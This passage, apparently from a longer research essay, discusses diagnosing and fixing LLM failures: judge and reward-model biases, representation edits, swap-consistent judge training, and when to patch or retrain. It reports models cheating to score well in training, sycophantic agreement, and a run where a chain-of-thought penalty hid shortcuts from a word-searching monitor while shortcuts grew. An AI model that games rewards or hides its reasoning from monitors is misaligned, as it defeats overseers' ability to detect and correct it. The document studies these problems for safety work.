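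Interactions between components can also go unnoticed, because patching one component at a time generally can't reveal them. Suppose patching one attention head raises an answer's score by 0.5. The effect may be different if a head that feeds into it also changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examined pairs of components in three models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they expected from the connection between the two components was over ten times as visible, by a mean-square measure, when they patched both at once.

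Their more direct test uses four runs, one for each combination of an original or changed earlier head with an original or replaced output from the later head. The table for the mountain bet has the same layout. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. Kadu and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, but it shows that an interaction can be measured and may be small. It is therefore still worth trying to separate two causes that can interact.

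### The assistant and the text predictor

Marks and colleagues also distinguish behavior that comes from the traits of a character, which they call the Assistant, from behavior that comes from the text predictor that produces this character. A base model learns to continue text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, and post-training then selects and refines the Assistant from among these characters.

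Marks and colleagues compare the predictor to a novelist. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. They attribute miscounted letters to the predictor's limits. They suggest a similar explanation for an exchange in which Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, said that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. The predictor may have been combining a character who knows arithmetic with one who says "no" to questions that look like tricks.

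This division suggests another test, which is to change who is speaking. In the expense case, the model could continue a report written by a strict auditor. If it still approved too many bills, the cause would probably not be the Assistant's eagerness to help. This division differs from the one between learned and structural causes, because the predictor's knowledge and habits are also learned, and a wrong letter count may come partly from the tokenizer.

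The test is imperfect because the Assistant's traits can affect other voices the model writes in. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin and request a harmless task for heads or a harmful one for tails. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message rather than reply to it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the message, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

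One explanation is that post-training spread the Assistant's preferences to everything the model writes. Another is that the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views of the network, from an alien agent that merely plays the Assistant to a neutral simulator in which only the character has goals. They don't think the current evidence settles the question.

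*If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats motives as useful summaries of behavior. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, that a system really has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behavior well. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the more cautious terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, go further, arguing that the characters have real minds, which arise from the exchange between user and model and not from the network alone. Part of their argument is that predicting a conversation from the underlying computation would be hopelessly complex.

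An investigator can test for a motive without choosing between these views. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives the example of models that cheat to score well in training. A model motivated to score well may look for new ways to do so after release, while one with a collection of narrow habits is less likely to. The two could behave identically in training, so an investigator would have to test them in new situations to tell them apart.

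Some misbehavior may not fit any motive. *From personas to intentions* mentions meaningless strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests, and calls such cases "essentially artifactual". A motive that explained them would probably predict little else about the model's behavior. "It grants requests" is a good summary of the expense model if it also predicts how the model handles refunds and deadline extensions. If the model refuses those when it should, the company needs a narrower explanation for the hotel bills.

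## Choosing a fix that matches the cause

The company that checks hotel bills could take an afternoon to move its travel policy to a better place in the prompt. Retraining the model to resist customers' requests would take much longer and might change other behavior. In the parcel tests, moving the policy lowered wrong approvals by nine points, but the customer's request had raised them by 22. Moving the policy is worth doing, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

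### Changing the procedure

The simplest fix for a position effect is to move or repeat text. In Ok and Lee's experiments, for instance, models answered more questions correctly when the prompt put the passage first or repeated the options after the passage. Such changes take almost no effort, but the best place for a text depends on the model and the layout.

For LLM judges, the usual remedy is to compare the answers in both orders. *Judging the Judges* tested nine remedies on five models from 2024 and 2025. One uses both orders and counts a pair as a tie unless the same answer wins in each. Another asks for step-by-step reasoning in a single call. A third combines these two methods and has the judge score each answer on five criteria.

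The table shows how much three of the methods changed agreement with the correct or human verdict, in percentage points. MT-Bench contributed 400 comparisons of answers to ordinary chat questions. LLMBar contributed 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal:

| Judge | MT-Bench: both orders | MT-Bench: reasoning | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: both orders | LLMBar: reasoning | LLMBar: combined |
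|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 | +7.2 | +11.5 | −4.0 | +13.0 | +4.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −11.1 | +3.0 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | −6.5 | +4.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 | +2.0 | +7.5 | −1.5 | +3.0 | +1.0 |

The smaller gains on MT-Bench may be due to chance, since 400 comparisons can reliably detect only changes of about four or five points.

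The losses on LLMBar come largely from the scoring. Every pair in LLMBar has a right answer, so a tie always counts as a mistake. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 of 100 pairs, wrong in both on 10, and changes its verdict on 20. If it sees each pair in only one order, it will be right on about 80, because it gets about half of the 20 right by luck. The both-orders method turns all 20 into ties, so the judge scores only 70. It is no worse at recognizing good answers, and the ties may be useful to a developer who sends them to a human reader.

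A developer who can read the judge's probabilities can also avoid many ties by averaging the log-odds from the two orders, which cancels a constant preference for a slot. If answer A has log-odds of 1.6 when it comes first and −0.4 when it comes second, the verdict flips with the order, but the average of 0.6 still favors A with a probability of about 65%.

Reasoning was the safest of the three methods because it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. Combining it with both orders also made the second call more useful, reducing Claude Sonnet 4's ties on the MT-Bench pairs from 32.8% to 12.5%. The tie rule only records when the judge can't tell the answers apart, while the longer prompt apparently helped it do so.

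Using the best judging procedure can matter more than using the most expensive model. With the combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people on 71.0% of MT-Bench pairs at about $0.001 per verdict, while Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 69.5% at about $0.015.

### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging over both orders removes only preferences based on an answer's position. A preference for long, flattering or attractively formatted answers depends on the answer itself, so it has the same effect in both orders and remains in full after averaging.

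*Judging the Judges* measured one such preference by showing judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Judging in both orders, the most common remedy, changed these scores by at most 0.06. That remedy targets position bias, which was the smallest bias in the study. When the two answers were identical, the preference for either position never exceeded 0.04.

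Some of the preference for markdown could be reasonable, because formatting can make an answer easier to read. But two human annotators chose the markdown version only 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49. None of the methods reliably reduced the preference for longer answers.

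The right remedy therefore depends on which bias a particular judge has. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured twelve biases in 18 judges. They took verdicts that were originally correct, introduced a misleading feature, and counted how many verdicts became wrong. For length and flattery, they rewrote the worse answer to be longer or more agreeable to the user. For position, they moved the better answer from first place to second:

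| Judge | Position | Length | Flattery or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 25.4% | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% | 41.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 11.2% | 8.1% |
| Auto-J-13B | 15.5% | 73.8% | 50.3% |

Judging in both orders would address Kimi's largest weakness of the three. Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge, would still be easily misled by length and flattery. (The position test catches only a preference for the first slot, so it would miss a judge that favors the second.)

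This kind of mismatch is risky when verdicts become training data. Once a developer averages over orders, the verdicts look consistent, but the next model can still learn a preference for flattery from them, and the swap test won't reveal it.

### Editing the network

Some fixes change a single step of the computation. GlitchPatch, for example, only replaces the splits of listed tokens. *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh et al., 2024) describes attention calibration, an early fix of this kind for neglect of the middle of a prompt. Hsieh and colleagues treated the attention a document receives as the sum of its relevance and a bias from its position. They estimated the bias by putting a meaningless document in the same position and measuring the attention it received.

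Suppose a document at the start gets 8% of the attention and one in the middle gets 5%. If a meaningless document would get 7% at the start and 2% in the middle, subtracting these baselines leaves 1% and 3%, so the middle document is more relevant. Calibration then shifts attention toward it. The method resembles the "N/A" correction for few-shot prompts, and both assume that the effects of position and content add together, which may not be true. It also requires access to the network's attention weights, which users of commercial models don't have.

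Later, *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* rescaled one dimension of the model's internal vectors, and Mukherjee and Sitaram disabled attention heads in models used as judges. Such edits may be less useful in newer models, since GPT-5.2 rarely overlooked documents in the middle of the prompt.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried to remove biases from five reward models. For each bias, they built pairs of inputs that differed mainly in one feature, such as a long and a short correct answer to the same question. As Goodfire did for compliance, they took the difference between the two groups' average internal vectors, here scaled to length one, as a direction p for the feature. They then removed that direction from each new vector h:

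h_new = h − (p · h)p

If p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), the dot product p · h is 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. Vectors in a real model have thousands of values, so the edit leaves nearly all of their other content in place.

The table gives three biases before and after the edit. The length column shows how many points more often a model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one when the correct answer is long. The hedging column shows the accuracy lost when the correct answer begins "I'm not entirely sure". The position column shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions, on math questions:

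| Reward model | Length | Hedging | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 |

The edit almost eliminated the penalty for hedging and greatly reduced length bias in four of the five models. It largely fixed position bias only in DeBERTa. When Fein and colleagues removed several directions together, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They accepted any loss below five points, which is generous because about five points separate the top five models on that benchmark's leaderboard.

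Sycophancy was harder to fix than position bias. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right without a user's suggestion, then added one. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred the answer that agreed with it 24 to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other trade-off. The reason may be that users are often right, so agreement with them is evidence that an answer is correct, whereas an answer's position is unrelated to its quality.

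The ease of removing a bias with an edit does not reliably indicate where the bias came from. Preferences for long answers and for agreement can both come from human choices in the training data, but only the preference for long answers was easy to subtract.

### Training judges to survive a swap

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges to reason and included a reward that a judge earned only by picking the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is right in exactly one of the two orders, so it would earn an ordinary reward for correct verdicts half the time but would never earn the stricter one.

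On JudgeBench, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 32.3% to 42.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 48.6% to 60.0% for one with 70 billion. The stricter reward doesn't account for the whole gain, because the training also taught the models to reason about answers. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by another method, had reached 56.6% at the larger size. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general reasoning model, scored 68.9%.

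Adding both orders to the training data works less well than one might expect. *J4R* (2025) points out that the model then treats the two versions as unrelated examples. The reinforcement learning method that these projects use compares each verdict's reward with the average for a group of verdicts on the same prompt. If a judge always picks the first slot, every verdict in one order gets a reward of 1 and every verdict in the other gets 0. The rewards within each group are identical, so the judge learns nothing from them. If training pools the two groups, the average is 0.5, so training makes the right verdicts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

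*MJ1* (2026) uses pooling of this kind for a judge that handles images as well as text. It takes 32 completed judgments, swaps the order of the answers, and regenerates only the final evaluation and scores. This saves computing time, but because the swapped version reuses the earlier reasoning, it may miss effects of order on that reasoning.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10, so the order of answers can't affect the score. This fixes position bias more thoroughly, though such a judge can still favor long or flattering answers.

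Other projects reward broader kinds of consistency. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards stable verdicts across evaluation settings in its final stage of training. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) deals with judges that contradict themselves when they apply several rules at once. It trained Gemma-4-31B to make its verdict on a whole set of rules match its earlier verdicts on each rule separately. The trained model differed from the original on 36.4% of the whole-set verdicts but only 3.7% of the single-rule ones, and some inconsistency remained.

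Verdicts can agree and still be wrong. The same work calls it equally valid to do the reverse, training the single-rule verdicts to match the whole-set ones. Suppose there are ten rules, the judge wrongly reports a violation of each in 5% of innocent cases, and these errors are independent. The judge will then report at least one violation in 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of innocent cases. Training the whole-set verdict to match the single-rule verdicts would make the judge consistent but often wrong. The reward in *J1* avoids this by requiring the verdict to be correct as well as stable, but that requires knowing the right answers.

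### Changing the reward, the data or the instruction

When a reward teaches a model a bad habit, the fix that most closely matches the cause is to change the reward, as OpenAI did for its models' goblin habit. Removing the training examples responsible can also work, as it did for most of the harmful compliance in OLMo 2.

Zhou and colleagues add examples instead. They create worse answers that contain a feature the judge tends to favor, such as a confident tone or an invented citation, and train the judge to reject them. They report that this reduces bias while largely preserving general accuracy. The approach depends on a list of known biases, so it doesn't directly protect against biases that nobody has noticed.

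Training on corrected data can also overshoot. Developers of the four newer reward models in the table curated the training data to remove the old preference for long answers. These models now have negative length scores because they prefer short answers too strongly. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was long.

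Better measurements of training could help developers avoid such guesses. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. In a case like the goblins, developers might be able to use it to measure how much the suspected reward contributed, then change that reward and leave the others alone.

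If the model has misread its situation, rewriting the instruction is the easiest fix and the one that best matches the cause, as the clarified shutdown instructions showed. But the reminder to Mythos 5 worked less well once it was a few turns back, so a good instruction may need repeating even if recency didn't cause the original problem.

### Training that hides the symptom

A penalty can teach a model to stop showing signs of a behavior while the behavior continues. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the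 share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those with some mention fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the total number of shortcuts grew.

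In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which ordinary training for high scores could have produced anyway.

Reinforcement learning may not always make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, and *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier experiments disagreed on whether it does. When it does, it also damages the evidence investigators need for their next diagnosis. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases where Anthropic accidentally trained against this written reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), and warns that deliberate misbehavior could then look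 accidental. Later models could partly inherit the misleading style if developers use the affected model's reasoning to start their training.

### Acting before the cause is clear

Developers often have to choose a fix while they are still unsure of the cause. Suppose the choice is between a patch, such as a filter or a new prompt layout, and retraining. Let p be the probability that the behavior comes from a trained aim that would find a way around the patch. The patch costs a and retraining costs b. L is the harm if the developer patches a trained aim, and l is the harm if the developer retrains a model whose fault was really an artifact. Retraining has the lower expected cost when

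a + pL > b + (1 − p)l

which is the same as

p > (b − a + l) / (L + l)

With a = 1, b = 10, L = 100 and l = 5, the threshold is 14/105, or about 13%. Retraining costs ten times as much as the patch in this example, yet it is the better choice even if an artifact is much the likelier explanation. The threshold depends heavily on the stakes:

| Change to the example | Retrain if p is above |
|---|---|
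| None | 13% |
| A missed aim does ten times the harm (L = 1,000) | 1.4% |
| A missed aim does a fifth of the harm (L = 20) | 56% |
| Retraining costs five times as much (b = 50) | 51% |

Wrongly approved hotel bills would seldom justify L = 100, but the company's 72% estimate that training would help more is above the threshold even with L = 20. An agent that can delete a company's records is closer to the second row, where a small suspicion is enough.

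The rule assumes that the developer must choose one fix. Doing both costs 11 in the original example and avoids both kinds of harm, if the fixes don't interfere with each other. That is less than either fix alone costs when p is between 10% and 80%. Choosing only one makes sense when the developer is fairly sure of the cause or doesn't have the resources for both.

It also assumes that retraining removes the aim. If there is a chance r that it only hides the aim, the harm L can still occur, and the threshold becomes

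p > (b − a + l) / ((1 − r)L + l)

With r = 0.5, it rises from 13% to 25%. With r = 0.9, it rises to 93%, so a developer who expects training to suppress only the symptom should almost never choose training over the patch. Neither option is very good in that case, and the money would be better spent on a different kind of training or on limiting what the model can do.

More diagnosis is often worthwhile. If the probability p of a trained aim is 10%, patching has an expected cost of 1 + 10 = 11. With a perfect test, the developer would retrain in one case out of ten and patch in the other nine, for an average cost of 1.9. Compared with patching untested, the test would be worth up to 9.1, nearly the cost of retraining. A weaker test can also change the decision. A result four times as likely under a trained aim would raise p from 10% to about 31%, well above the original threshold.

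A developer who has to act before the cause is known can save a copy of the original model and run the missing tests on it later. If the fix is a filter, logging what it blocks shows whether the model's outputs have started to change in ways that could get around it.
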